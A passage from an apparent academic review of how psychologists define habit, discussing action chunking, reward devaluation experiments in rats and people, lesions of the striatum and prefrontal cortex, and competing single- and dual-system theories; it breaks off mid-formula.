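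Gardner could accept most of this, because on his definition Sunday afternoon automatically gives John an impulse to play tennis, even if he then stops to think. John's case is a good objection to the claim that a habit can explain an act only when the person doesn't deliberate. But research that Douskos cites suggests that strong habits narrow the options people consider, so John's habit may still have worked automatically by limiting what came to mind.

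Douskos's other main example is harder to handle in this way. Helen always stays at the same hotel in London. Her friends have convinced her that others are better for the price, but after thinking carefully about where to book, she chooses her usual hotel because she feels at home there. Sophie usually stays at the same hotel too, but this time she books it only because a conference organiser recommended it, and she would have followed any other recommendation. Helen's past visits explain her choice in a way that Sophie's don't, even though Helen did nothing automatically.

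In ordinary English, Helen stays there out of habit. But she knows what she wants from the hotel, and if a new owner made it feel unfamiliar, she would probably book somewhere else. Her past visits have given her a preference, and her choice to act on it is goal-directed. Psychologists have a good reason to distinguish her from the man who reaches for the salt after deciding to give it up, because Helen's friends could change her behaviour by persuading her that she would feel just as comfortable elsewhere, whereas the man needs no persuading, since he already agrees with his doctor.

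## Should a habit be defined as a sequence of actions run off as one unit?

One of Gardner's two bathers decides to have a shower and then washes in his usual order without thinking. Dezfouli and Balleine propose that habits in general work like this. Someone who often performs several actions in the same order eventually combines them into an action chunk, and a goal-directed process determines only whether she starts it. Each action then leads to the next without her evaluating what it produces.

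Their example is someone choosing between a restaurant on her side of the road and one across it. She compares the two and decides to cross. Walking to the crossing, looking left and stepping out then follow as a unit, and she doesn't decide again until she reads the menu. On the rival view, an arbitrator would decide at the crossing, at the kerb and at every later step whether habit or goal-directed control should choose the next action.

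Chunking saves effort. A task with five steps and two options at each step has 2⁵ = 32 possible routes, and someone who plans every step may have to compare them all. Someone with a practised sequence only has to decide whether to use it. The drawback is that she then carries out the steps without checking their results, which engineers call open-loop control.

Balleine and Dezfouli use this theory to define a habitual action as one that is fast, involves nearly the same movements each time, belongs to a chunked sequence, and is insensitive to its own consequences. They explain this insensitivity by the action's place in the sequence.

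The theory could also explain why the driver in Watson and colleagues' example ends up at her office on a Saturday after setting out for a friend's house. The first few turns may be the same on both routes, and once she has made them, the rest of the familiar route to work can follow.

### What happens inside a sequence

Suppose a woman comes home every evening, empties her letterbox, climbs the stairs and unlocks her door. Then her friends and her bank switch to email, and she gets only advertising, which she doesn't want. If these actions form a chunk, a sequence run off as one unit, she will probably go on emptying the letterbox, because she no longer decides about that step separately. But if she stopped wanting to go home, she should drop the whole sequence. A chunk should therefore become less frequent when the outcome of the whole sequence is devalued, but not when only the outcome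 of a step within it is.

Balleine and Dezfouli apply this to a rat that presses a lever and then approaches the tray where the pellet drops. At first the rat decides on each press separately, so it presses less if it no longer wants the pellet. With practice, pressing and approaching become a chunk, and the rat can press either as a separate action or as part of the chunk. Suppose that devaluing the pellets removes two-thirds of the separate presses and none of the presses in chunks.

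| Presses per minute (invented) | Separate presses | Presses followed by approach | All presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training, pellet valued | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Short training, pellet devalued | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Long training, pellet valued | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Long training, pellet devalued | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Devaluation affects each kind of press in the same way after short and long training, but the long-trained rats use the chunk more often. An experimenter who counts all the presses therefore sees a drop from 12 to 6 after short training and from 12 to 10 after long training. With ten rats in each group, she would probably miss the smaller drop and conclude that the long-trained rats press out of habit.

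Ostlund and colleagues looked for this pattern in real rats, in an analysis that Balleine and Dezfouli describe. They recorded whether each press in a devaluation test was followed by an approach to the tray. The rats pressed less for the devalued food overall, but presses followed by an approach decreased less than presses without one. The chunk made up a larger share of the presses for the devalued food, as in the table.

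The theory predicts this pattern, but it could also arise without chunks. Suppose a rat presses four times and then checks the tray, and does this three times a minute. Nine of its presses are not followed by an approach and three are. If it cares less about the pellets, it might press only twice before each check, which gives three presses of each kind. These numbers match the first two rows of the table, but the rat has only become less persistent. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare presses at the same point in a run.

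Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine reported another sign of chunking in 2014. Overtrained rats' lever pressing became more sensitive to devaluation as an extinction test went on. According to Balleine and Dezfouli, the sequence of pressing and approaching broke down when no pellets came, so the rats went back to deciding on each press separately. The late effect is useful evidence because goal-directed rats tend to differ most from their controls early in a test. Not knowing what the lever produced wouldn't explain it either, because the rats had no chance to relearn this. But the missing pellets might also have made the rats pay more attention to what they were doing, whether or not they had been using a chunk.

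The rat is a harder case than the woman with the letterbox, whose sequence gets her home and for whom the post is incidental. A rat approaches the tray to eat the pellet, so the pellet seems to be the outcome of the whole sequence, and devaluing it should make the rat choose the sequence less. Balleine and Dezfouli suggest that the chunk may grow with practice to include leaving the tray and turning back to the lever, which would put the pellet in the middle. But even then, it is hard to see why the rat would run the sequence except to get the pellet.

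People and animals might choose a sequence because it has a stored value from past rewards, as in model-free learning. Dezfouli and Balleine assume instead that they choose it for its outcome, but acknowledge that their own experiment with people doesn't settle this.

### Choosing two presses at once

In that experiment, 15 people each completed 270 trials of a gambling task. On each trial, a participant pressed one of two keys (here called left and right), and one of two slot machines (here called red and blue) appeared. She then pressed one of the two keys again, and either won money or didn't. The left key led to the red machine 70% of the time and to the blue machine 30% of the time, and the right key did the reverse. Each key on each machine had either a 70% or a 20% chance of paying out, and these chances changed from time to time.

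Suppose she presses left, gets the blue machine by chance, presses right and wins. If she plans ahead, she should press right first on the next trial, because right usually leads to the blue machine. If she just repeats first presses that led to a win, she should start with left again. Participants did some of each. Researchers had usually explained the repetition by model-free learning, but Dezfouli and Balleine point out that she might instead be repeating "left, then right" as a unit because she has learned that the pair wins.

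These explanations predict different second presses. If she presses left again and this time gets the red machine, model-free learning gives her no particular reason to press right, since she won on the blue one. If she has already chosen "left, then right", she will press right anyway. Dezfouli and Balleine therefore looked at trials on which the machine differed from the one on the previous trial. After a win, participants tended to repeat their second press if they had also repeated their first (p < .008 for the interaction). They didn't if they had changed their first press, so they weren't simply treating the two machines as the same.

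Participants were also faster when they completed a winning pair than when they departed from it. Balleine and Dezfouli's later summary gives times below 379 milliseconds for second presses within a sequence and above 437 milliseconds for the others. The second number is the cutoff that best divided fast presses from slow ones, according to a statistical procedure in the original analysis, rather than an average. After a losing trial, there was no significant difference in speed, which suggests that the delay wasn't just the time needed to switch keys. Dezfouli and Balleine also compared a family of models with sequences to a family without them, and could be roughly 99% confident that the family with sequences described the participants better.

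They later adapted the task for rats in *Learning the structure of the world* (2019). The rats had to learn the rules from experience, and at first they behaved as if each trial had only one stage. A rat that pressed left, then right, and got a reward would start the next trial with the right lever, the one it had pressed last. After more training, it started with the left lever instead. The rat might have learned that the task had two stages, or it might have been repeating "left, then right" as a unit. To find out, the researchers ran sessions in which the first press sometimes led to an unusual second stage, where a rat that chose one press at a time should have changed its second press. In that stage, rats that had just been rewarded and repeated their first press tended to repeat their second as well. The delay between the two presses also shortened with training.

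These experiments are good evidence that people and rats sometimes choose two actions in a single decision, but it is less clear that these pairs are habits. Someone who reads a six-digit code on her phone and types it into a website also performs a sequence without evaluating each step, but she has never typed that code before. A definition based on sequences must therefore require practice. In the gambling task, participants tended to repeat a pair of actions because it had just won, which makes it hard to distinguish a practised chunk from a short plan.

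### Do people use model-free learning as well?

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, accept that people use sequences but doubt that sequences explain everything. They point out that sequences can look like model-free reinforcement learning (RL) in the gambling task only because every trial ends either with money or without it. A participant who runs off "left, then right" as one unit can learn that it led to money without registering that she got there through an unusual machine.

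Morris and Cushman therefore used rewards between −5 and 5 points. Each key on each machine had its own value, which drifted over time, and the final screen showed which machine and key the participant had chosen. Suppose a participant presses left, happens to get the blue machine, and earns 4 points by pressing right. She learns that the right key on the blue machine is valuable. A planner should then prefer a sequence that starts with the right key, since that usually leads to the blue machine. Only a model-free learner should become more likely to press left. In simulations, a planner with sequences but no model-free learning looked model-free in the original task but not in the new one.

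The 96 people in Morris and Cushman's first experiment tended to repeat a first choice that had earned more points, even when it had led to the unusual machine (p < .0001 for the effect of reward). They also showed signs of planning, and they repeated and sped up their second choices as Dezfouli and Balleine's participants had. Morris and Cushman conclude that people use both model-free learning and sequences.

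Their result depends on participants keeping track of where their points came from. If participants noticed only whether they won or lost points, sequences could again look like model-free learning. But people were more likely to repeat a choice that had earned 4 points than one that had earned 1, so they weren't just sorting results into good and bad. A participant could still have kept an average score for "left, then right" without remembering the machine. That is less likely given Morris and Cushman's second experiment, from which they concluded that people choose between sequences by planning.

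If they are right, some repetitive behaviour comes from single actions that have been well rewarded. Morris and Cushman assume that these actions are habits. But Miller and his colleagues believe that model-free learning is not the right description of habits, and Morris and Cushman say that their results would need a different interpretation if that turned out to be true.

### Sequences that people choose for a goal

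Melnikoff and colleagues illustrate chunking with a regular tea drinker, who combines putting a teabag in the pot, adding hot water and pouring the tea into a cup into one unit. If she makes tea every afternoon, most people would call that a habit. On Dezfouli and Balleine's theory, she makes tea because she wants it, so the sequence as a whole is goal-directed and only the steps within it are habitual.

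In 2009, Ostlund, Winterbauer and Balleine trained rats on two sequences of actions, then either devalued the outcome of one sequence or delivered it regardless of what the rats did. According to Balleine and Dezfouli, the individual responses seemed insensitive to both changes, but the rats performed the affected sequence less. Balleine and Dezfouli argue that this result counts against Miller's proposal that habits store no values, because the rats must have taken account of the sequence's value.

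The same result makes it harder to define a habit as a chunk. By the usual test, the rats' sequences were goal-directed actions, even though each was a single unit. Balleine and Dezfouli avoid a contradiction by applying the word "habit" to the elements of a sequence, but this leads to odd descriptions of everyday behavior. A man who smokes after every meal would have a habit of flicking his lighter, but he would have a habit of smoking only if smoking were itself part of a longer sequence.

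*Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* suggests that the kind of training also matters. Rats learned to poke their noses into a series of holes in one rapid burst. Even after extended training, they responded less when the experimenters had devalued the food. But when the experimenters rewarded only perfect sequences and imposed a time-out for every error, the rats became insensitive to devaluation. So a rat that runs off a sequence quickly may or may not be sensitive to its outcome. A defender of the theory could say that the insensitive rats had built the sequence into a longer one, but this would be only a convenient assumption without separate evidence of where the longer sequence began and ended.

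### Breaking into a sequence

If a sequence runs as one unit, it should be hard to change an action in the middle. Grundmann, Arndt and colleagues tested this with 31 people in *Studying human habit formation through motor sequence learning* (2025). A dot appeared in one of four positions, and participants had to press the matching key quickly. They were not told that the dot kept repeating the same sequence of 12 positions. The experimenters then occasionally skipped a position and showed the next one instead. Participants sometimes pressed the key for the skipped position, and these slips became more common with training over two days. Only six people could recite the whole sequence afterwards.

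Frölich and colleagues tested a similar hidden sequence against a goal in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*. Their 100 participants had 600 milliseconds to press the key for a lit box. On about 15% of trials, two boxes lit up and participants could choose either. They knew which boxes were more likely to bring a reward, so they should have picked the better one whenever the two differed. During the sequence, one of the two boxes was always next in the familiar order.

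| Trials with one better and one worse box | Chose the better box, day one | Chose the better box, day two |
|---|---|---|
| The better box was next in the sequence | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| Random order, with no sequence | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The worse box was next in the sequence | 75.0% | 68.1% |

The sequence clearly influenced people's choices, and its influence grew with practice. But on the second day, when the sequence pointed to the worse box, they still broke off partway and chose the better one about two-thirds of the time. They usually did so even when they had little time to think.

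When both boxes had equal payoffs, the results surprised Frölich and colleagues. Participants followed the sequence 64.2% of the time if both boxes paid badly, but only 50.1% of the time, which is chance level, if both paid well. A sequence that runs unless something stops it should have had a strong influence here, since participants had no reason to resist it.

Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, used a revised version of the task with 60 people. They modelled the pull of the sequence by counting what each person had done before. For any two presses in a row, the strength of the habit of pressing a particular key next was

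R = (times this key followed those two presses) / (times any key followed those two presses).

If someone had pressed key 2 and then key 4 100 times, and pressed key 1 next on 90 of them, her habit of pressing key 1 at that point would have a strength of 0.9. Models with this habit term explained people's choices better than models based only on learned rewards. This supports the idea that earlier actions help to trigger later ones. But the formula describes a chain in which each press depends on the two before it, not a single unit that a person selects at the beginning. The boxes also lit up one at a time, so participants always had outside information as they acted.

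Wagner and colleagues also asked whether people reduce the influence of the sequence when it conflicts with their goal. For 30 of the 60 participants, there was substantial evidence for a model in which they do over one in which the habit's influence is constant. For seven, there was substantial evidence for the constant model. Across the whole group, the advantage of the more flexible models was small compared with the uncertainty, so this finding is tentative.

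A further analysis combined participants' choices with their reaction times. When the next box in the sequence was better, they seemed to lean towards it before the boxes lit up. When it was worse, they showed no such leaning, but took longer to gather evidence for a decision. If this is right, participants took account of the value of individual steps in the sequence, which they shouldn't do while a chunk is running, according to Dezfouli and Balleine's theory. A few hours of practice may have produced only a loose sequence, and Wagner and colleagues caution that everyday habits develop over much longer periods.

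### Habits with only one step

Some habits don't seem to be sequences. Hardwick's participants practised single key presses, and James's soldier simply dropped his hands. A definition that requires several actions would exclude both.

Balleine and Dezfouli say that a sequence can be quite short, and that an action that looks single often has others around it. Adams's experimenters counted lever presses, but the rats also had to turn towards the lever, walk to it, and go to the tray afterwards. The soldier had to let go of his dinner and straighten his arms. But almost any action can be divided this way. A rat on its first day of training also has to lift its paw, move it forward and push down, and it doesn't evaluate each movement separately. If that makes its press a habit, even the most carefully considered action contains habits.

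Balleine and Dezfouli could accept this, since they think that habits and goal-directed control work together in nearly everything an animal does. But they would then need another way to distinguish Adams's briefly trained rats from his overtrained ones, because both groups pressed the lever with a practised series of movements. On their theory, the groups differ in how much of their behaviour they evaluate as a unit. Researchers can look for where that unit begins and ends in the timing of the movements, but to confirm that a rat no longer evaluates the press by itself, they have to devalue the pellet and see whether the rat keeps pressing.

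## Do the findings support two separate systems?

Calling a rat's lever pressing habitual because devaluing the outcome doesn't affect it assumes that learned behaviour is controlled in exactly two ways, so whatever isn't goal-directed must be habitual. If there were a third way, an insensitive response might belong to that instead. If there were only one, insensitivity would just mean that this process had worked badly or was serving another goal.

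Pavlovian responses are one candidate for a third kind of behaviour. An animal makes them because a signal predicts food or danger, whatever the response itself achieves. For example, Heyes and Dickinson's pigeon kept pecking although each peck cancelled its food. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that such responses are as insensitive as habits to changes in what they produce, although devaluing the food often weakens them. Contingency degradation therefore can't distinguish a habit from a Pavlovian response.

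### Damage to the striatum and the prefrontal cortex

The best evidence for two systems comes from rats with brain damage. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged the dorsolateral striatum in some rats and gave others sham surgery. This region is the upper outer part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select movements. All the rats then learned to press a lever for sucrose on an interval schedule, which tends to produce habits.

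Lithium put both groups off the sucrose to a similar extent. The rats with sham surgery still pressed about as much as rats without the aversion, as Yin and colleagues had also reported in *From habits to actions* (2002). The rats with damage pressed less, so they had remained goal-directed. In *Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation* (2005), Faure, Haberland and colleagues found that destroying the dopamine supply to the striatum also interfered with habits. According to *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, the activity of single neurons in the dorsolateral striatum also changes as habits form.

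Damage to the upper inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, has the opposite effect and makes rats insensitive to devaluation. Watson and colleagues cite Killcross and Coutureau, who reported a similar contrast in the prefrontal cortex in 2003. Each of their rats learned one response in a chamber where it earned about 500 rewards and another in a chamber where it earned only 50. The researchers then let the rats eat their fill of one reward before testing both responses.

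| Rats | After 50 rewards | After about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery | Sensitive to devaluation | Insensitive |
| Damage to the prelimbic cortex | Insensitive | Insensitive |
| Damage to the infralimbic cortex | Sensitive | Sensitive |

The prelimbic result is weak evidence for a habit system. Rats with prelimbic damage ignored devaluation after only 50 rewards, before they had much chance to form a habit. The damage may simply have impaired their goal-directed control, as Balleine and Dezfouli say of such lesions in general.

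The infralimbic and dorsolateral results are better evidence, because the damage seems to have removed something that had been keeping the rats insensitive.

Balleine and Dezfouli describe another finding that helps interpret the prelimbic result. When a lever delivers devalued food, even extensively trained rats soon stop pressing it, but rats with damage to the network for goal-directed control keep pressing, although they won't eat the food. If these rats had only forgotten what the lever produced, they should have stopped when they saw the pellet. The damage may have made them slow to learn from what had just happened, but something other than wanting the food was still making them press.

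These regions might still have different roles from those proposed in the dual-system framework. Bouton describes an experiment by Shipman and others in which rats practised one response extensively and another only moderately. Switching off the prelimbic cortex with a drug reduced the moderately practised response, and switching off the infralimbic cortex reduced the extensively practised one. But devaluing the outcome reduced both responses, so both were goal-directed. Bouton concludes that the infralimbic cortex may be important for any extensively practised behaviour, whether or not it is a habit. If so, researchers can't confirm that a response is a habit by showing that it depends on this region.

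### Two levers and two foods

If each reward strengthens a stimulus-response (S-R) link, enough rewards should make any response habitual. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, describe a 1985 experiment in which this didn't happen. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats extensively on two actions, each earning a different food, and then gave them an aversion to one of the foods. In the extinction test, the rats specifically cut back on the action that had earned that food.

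The rats didn't stop altogether, and some researchers took the remaining responses as a sign of habit. Eder and Dignath suggest that the rats may have been checking whether the action still produced nothing, or that the aversion was incomplete.

Watson and colleagues cite this work and a 2010 study by Kosaki and Dickinson as evidence that habits don't emerge when animals learn more than one response-outcome (R-O) relation. They find this troubling because people readily form habits while surrounded by choices. The number of foods may matter as well as the number of levers. According to *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, an earlier study found that rats trained extensively on two levers stayed sensitive to the outcome only if the levers earned different foods. One of the paper's own experiments didn't fit this pattern, so it remains unclear whether the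 number of foods matters.

Even after a rat has pressed a lever thousands of times, whether the pressing becomes a habit seems to depend partly on what else is in the chamber. This is a problem for the traditional account of how stimulus-response links develop, although it doesn't show that there are no such links.

### Rewards that come as no surprise

The predictability of a reward also seems to matter. In 2018, Thrailkill and others described rats in Bouton's laboratory that were still goal-directed after 66 sessions. These rats heard a 30-second tone that did not always bring food.

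The researchers then compared rats that could earn food during every tone with rats that could earn it during half of the tones. They matched the groups for the number of rewarded presses. Devaluing the food had no effect on pressing in the first group but reduced it in the second. The same number of rewarded presses had apparently produced a habit in the first group and a goal-directed action in the second.

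Bouton explains this through attention. According to Pearce and Hall's theory, animals stop attending to a signal once they know exactly what it predicts, but keep attending to one that is sometimes wrong. Bouton proposes that animals treat their own behaviour similarly. When food comes during every tone, a rat has little reason to attend to its pressing, and it begins to press out of habit.

Bouton's laboratory found the same difference with tones lasting only six seconds. But when the signal was a lever sliding into the chamber, rats formed habits even when only half the insertions led to food. Bouton suggests that the lever is so noticeable that the unrewarded trials did little to weaken it as a signal, though he says he doesn't fully understand the result.

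Repetition still matters when food is predictable. When food was available on every trial, rats were still goal-directed after moderate training and formed habits only with more. Repetition seems to be necessary in these experiments, but it isn't enough, and the simple S-R account doesn't explain why.

### Habits that disappear in another chamber

Bouton once drove to his laboratory on a Sunday when he meant to go to the grocery store. As soon as he noticed, he turned around and went to the store. His laboratory has found that rats can also switch from habit back to goal-directed control, sometimes for surprisingly small reasons.

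In one experiment, rats pressed a lever until they had a habit. Half then had a single session in which the lever produced a different pellet, sucrose instead of grain or the reverse. The researchers devalued the original pellet and tested all the rats. Those that had experienced the change now pressed less, while the others continued as before. In another experiment, half an hour of eating an unrelated food just before the test was enough to restore sensitivity. (That is awkward for researchers who devalue food by feeding rats until they are full, since the meal itself might switch a habit off.)

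A change of surroundings can have the same effect. Steinfeld and Bouton briefly trained rats to press a lever in one chamber, enough to produce a goal-directed action, and then trained them for much longer in another that looked, smelled and felt different. They devalued the food in both chambers. The rats pressed out of habit in the second chamber but were goal-directed again in the first. In a further experiment, rats that had formed a habit in the second chamber were goal-directed in a third, where they had never pressed a lever.

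Bouton compares this with extinction. A rat that has stopped pressing because the food stopped will often start again in a new place, so it hasn't lost what it originally learned. He thinks practice likewise adds an S-R association that suppresses, but doesn't erase, the rat's knowledge of what pressing earns. The habit depends on the place where it formed, while the goal-directed action transfers more easily to new places.

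These results count against the idea that habit is the fixed endpoint of practice, but they support two kinds of learning. If the rat had lost its R-O knowledge, changing the chamber couldn't have restored that knowledge, and if the rat had learned nothing else, it is unclear why it ignored devaluation in the second chamber.

The findings also suggest another explanation for why de Wit and colleagues failed to produce habits in people. Bouton says that their participants may have formed habits before some unidentified feature of the procedure switched them back to goal-directed action. That is possible, but researchers could say the same about any failed attempt to produce a habit. To support this explanation, they would need to find the feature, remove it and show that the habit appears.

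### Cues that signal what an action earns

Besides evoking a response directly or bringing an outcome to mind, a cue can signal what an animal's response will currently produce. Psychologists write this hierarchical association as S-(R-O), and it was another possible explanation of Colwill's transfer experiment. For example, a shopper knows from an "open" sign that pushing the door will let her in, but she pushes it only if she wants to enter.

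This possibility weakens some otherwise good evidence for S-R learning. *Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals* describes a task in which rats had to press a lever when a light was on and pull a chain when they heard a tone. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum do badly at such tasks. The paper argues that the task requires S-R associations, because knowing that both responses earn food, or that both cues signal food, doesn't tell the rat which response to make. But a rat could succeed by learning that the lever earns food during the light and the chain earns food during the tone, which is S-(R-O) knowledge.

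An experiment by Seabrooke and others, described by Eder and Dignath, suggests that people use such knowledge. It tested transfer, the effect by which a cue for a reward prompts a response that earns it. When the experimenters told participants that each cue showed which response would not be rewarded, the participants' preferences reversed. A simple chain from the cue to the reward to the response wouldn't produce this reversal. Adding a demanding second task eliminated the reversal but not the ordinary transfer effect. Explicit beliefs about what a response will earn therefore seem to guide some choices, while a less demanding process guides others.

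That less demanding process doesn't fit easily into either system. Holland found, as Rescorla had, that a cue for a food still prompted extra responses after rats had acquired an aversion to the food. An S-R link can't explain these extra responses, because the cue had never accompanied them in training. They are therefore habits if insensitivity defines habit, but not under the dual-system framework, in which habits come from S-R links.

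### Dickinson's theory with a correlation added

Perez and Dickinson published a new version of the rate correlational view in 2020. Its central quantity is the correlation between how much an animal responds and how much reward it gets, measured over recent stretches of time:

r = covariance of presses and pellets / (standard deviation of presses × standard deviation of pellets)

Goal-directed control is strong when r is high, because the animal then has good evidence that pressing brings food. As r falls, this control weakens, and a habit process that depends on rewards closely following responses has more influence.

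Suppose a rat presses 20 times in half of its minutes and 40 times in the rest. On the ratio schedule from the earlier example, it gets an average of 2 pellets in a slow minute and 4 in a fast one. Because the two kinds of minute are equally common, r is half the difference between these averages, which is 1, divided by the standard deviation of pellets per minute. With chance variation included, the standard deviation is about 1.9, so r is about 0.52.

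On the interval schedule, the averages are about 1.82 and 1.90. Dividing half the difference, 0.04, by the standard deviation of about 1.3 gives an r of about 0.03. The next table adds two cases.

| Schedule and behaviour (invented) | Presses per minute | Average pellets per minute | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, uneven pressing | 20 or 40 | 2 or 4 | 0.52 |
| Interval, uneven pressing | 20 or 40 | 1.82 or 1.90 | 0.03 |
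| Ratio, steady pressing after long practice | 38 or 42 | 3.8 or 4.2 | 0.10 |
| Interval, with every other minute spent on a second lever for a different food | 0 or 40 | 0 or 1.90 | Over 0.7 |

The third row shows how practice could weaken goal-directed control even though each press is still just as likely to earn food. The last row could explain why Colwill and Rescorla's rats stayed sensitive. Whenever a rat moves to the other lever, it stops getting the first food, so it keeps learning that this food depends on pressing the first lever. If both levers produced the same food, the pellets would continue after the rat moved, and the correlation would vanish. The theory therefore explains why training with two foods might prevent habits when training with two levers and one food doesn't.

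But Thrailkill's experiment is hard to reconcile with the correlation theory. Rats that press only during a tone earn food only then, so pressing and food stayed correlated across the session in both groups. Yet the rats that could earn food in every tone still formed a habit. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* mentions other contrary results, including a study by DeRusso and others of mice on interval schedules with fixed or variable waits. Both schedules relate overall pressing to overall food in the same way, so on the theory they should produce habits equally readily, but they did not.

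Animals would also need to keep track of responses and rewards over time. *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task* suggests that people may find this harder when they have a second task. Researchers could therefore test the theory by distracting people, which should weaken goal-directed control most on ratio schedules, where responses and rewards are correlated.

Bouton mainly objects that Perez and Dickinson assume habit learning erases what the animal knew about the action and its outcome. If it did, a surprising pellet or a different chamber couldn't restore sensitivity to the outcome. He thinks the theory would need significant changes to accommodate these findings. It might still work if animals stored the correlation they had learned in one place and could use it again elsewhere, but Perez and Dickinson would then have to explain how habit suppresses that knowledge.

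### Two processes that work together

Most versions of the dual-system framework describe habit and goal-directed control as competitors. Balleine and Dezfouli prefer the associative-cybernetic model, in which ordinary actions need both. The model develops Thorndike's idea that a situation first produces an urge to respond, and this urge then brings the likely consequences to mind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat needs a total signal of 1 to press a lever. Seeing the lever activates an S-R link that supplies 0.6, which isn't enough. But this signal makes the rat think of pressing, and then of the pellet. If the rat likes the pellet, the thought of it adds 0.6 and the rat presses. If the pellet disgusts the rat, the thought subtracts 0.4 and it doesn't press. The model avoids an old difficulty with Tolman's approach, which didn't explain what would make a rat act on its thoughts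 about food and levers.

Ostlund and Balleine found support for this division of labour. Their rats alternated between two responses, for example earning grain with one and then sucrose with the other. After the rats had stopped responding because no food was coming, the researchers gave them a free portion of grain. The rats then made the response that earned sucrose, as they had usually done after eating grain. If the free grain had made them want more grain, they should have made the response that earned it. Giving the rats an aversion to grain didn't weaken the free grain's effect on which response they made.

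The grain seems to have acted as a stimulus that determined which response the rats made. In a related experiment, the researchers used the foods explicitly as cues and devalued the food that the cued response would earn. The rats still made the same response to the cue, but less vigorously. Which response they made apparently depended on something like an S-R link, and how vigorously they made it depended on the value of the outcome.

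If this model is right, an S-R link can't distinguish habits from goal-directed actions, because both have one. A habit would be an action that the animal carries out without an effective check on its consequences. This model alone doesn't explain why the check sometimes fails after long practice, since thinking of a disgusting pellet should always keep the rat from pressing. Balleine and Dezfouli propose that the press has become part of a chunk, and that the animal evaluates only the chunk as a whole. The experiments with free food support the idea that the two processes work together, but they don't test the chunking explanation.

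### When control is not worth the effort

Eder and Dignath would attribute insensitivity to something other than the habit itself. They describe a man, Tom, who drinks a beer every evening when he gets home from work. One day his wife buys a brand he dislikes. On their view, whether he finishes it anyway depends on whether stopping himself is worth the effort.

They use a theory called expected value of control. A person compares what she would gain by overriding an automatic tendency with the effort it would take:

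value of control = sum of (probability × payoff) for each possible result − cost of control

Suppose that avoiding a slightly unpleasant drink is worth 2 points to Tom, avoiding a revolting one is worth 10, and stopping himself subtracts 3. If he is sure of the results, stopping has a net value of −1 for the unpleasant drink and +7 for the revolting one. He finishes the first and puts down the second, although his habit is the same in both cases. Eder and Dignath conclude that insensitivity to outcomes is "not an intrinsic design feature of habits" and depends on the system that controls them.

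In one of Eder and Dignath's experiments on reward cues, participants worked for several currencies, and the researchers then made one worthless and doubled the value of another. The cue for the worthless currency became less effective at prompting people to work for it, but the cue for the doubled one had no more effect than before. If the cues had worked through the current value of the money, doubling a currency's value should have made its cue more effective. Eder and Dignath think that participants overrode the tendency to follow a cue only when following it would have led to a bad result.

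Colwill and Rescorla found something similar in rats. A cue for sucrose was still effective after they devalued the sucrose in the standard way, but not after they delivered it directly into the rats' mouths during the aversion training so that the rats couldn't refuse it. This fits the idea that weak devaluation doesn't change an automatic tendency, while strong devaluation gives the animal a reason to control it.

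Eder and Dignath acknowledge that they fitted the theory to findings they already had. But they also make the new prediction that even after strong devaluation, a cue should regain its influence if the experimenter makes control more effortful, for instance by making the task harder.

The theory applies less clearly to overtrained lever pressing. The experiments with currencies and sucrose used cues that had never accompanied the response in training. Adams gave his rats the same kind of aversion after short and long training, and only the long-trained ones ignored it. Eder and Dignath could say that a well-practised press is harder to override. But then practice has made the response less sensitive to its outcome, and the habit is part of the explanation.

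### Could there be only one system?

Some psychologists explain habits without a separate habit system. Moors and De Houwer have argued that a goal-directed process can itself be fast and automatic, and Kruglanski and Szumowska argue that goals drive habitual behaviour. On this view, practice helps a person choose an action faster, but she still acts because she expects it to serve some purpose. If she continues after an experimenter has devalued the outcome, she probably had another goal.

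Eder and Dignath accept part of this. Tom may not be drinking for the taste, but he wants a relaxing evening, and beer is part of that. His drinking could be insensitive to its immediate result and still depend on a more distant goal. If he stopped wanting relaxing evenings, he might stop drinking beer.

Slips are harder to explain in this way. When Bouton drove to his laboratory on a Sunday, he wanted groceries, so the trip seems to have served no purpose. Defenders of a single system can answer that the familiar road briefly activated the goal of getting to work. But if familiar surroundings can activate a goal regardless of what a person currently wants, that goal works much like an S-R link.

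The two explanations might still make different predictions. For example, two men might have driven the same route to work for thirty years. One has just retired, while the other is on holiday for a fortnight. Both sometimes turn towards the office when they mean to go to the shops. If the road activates the goal of getting to work, the retired man should make this mistake less often, because that goal has lost its value for good. If the road triggers the turn directly, they should make it about equally often until one of them has practised a different route. Defenders of a single system could say that the road still activates the retired man's old goal, but they would need evidence of that goal other than the wrong turn.

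A theory with only a goal-directed process would also need to explain the effects of brain lesions. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum makes rats insensitive to changes in what they want, perhaps because it impairs that process. It is much harder to explain why damage to the dorsolateral striatum would make the same process respond better to such changes.

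## Do the definitions pick out the same behaviour?

Suppose that any behaviour that is insensitive to its outcome, a response to a cue, automatic, or part of a chunk always has the other three properties too. Researchers could then define habits by whichever property was easiest to measure, and they would be studying the same thing whether they used a questionnaire about flossing or recorded a rat's lever presses. But if some behaviours have only some of these properties, researchers with different definitions are studying different things under one name.

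To find out whether the definitions pick out the same behaviour, researchers have to measure at least two marks of habit in the same animals or people. They can test whether practice that increases one mark also increases another, or whether individuals who show more of one also show more of the other. These tests can give different answers, just as a typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up, even though fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones.

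### Rats that become automatic and stay goal-directed

Garr and Delamater (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence task*, studied whether rats stop taking an outcome into account as their movements become automatic. On each trial, the rat had two levers and pressed twice. Pressing left and then right earned a pellet, while any other pair led to a five-second wait and no pellet. Twenty-eight rats trained for 20 daily sessions and 27 trained for 60.

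One sign of automaticity was how repetitive a rat's choices were. There were four possible sequences, and if p is the proportion of trials on which a rat performed each one, then

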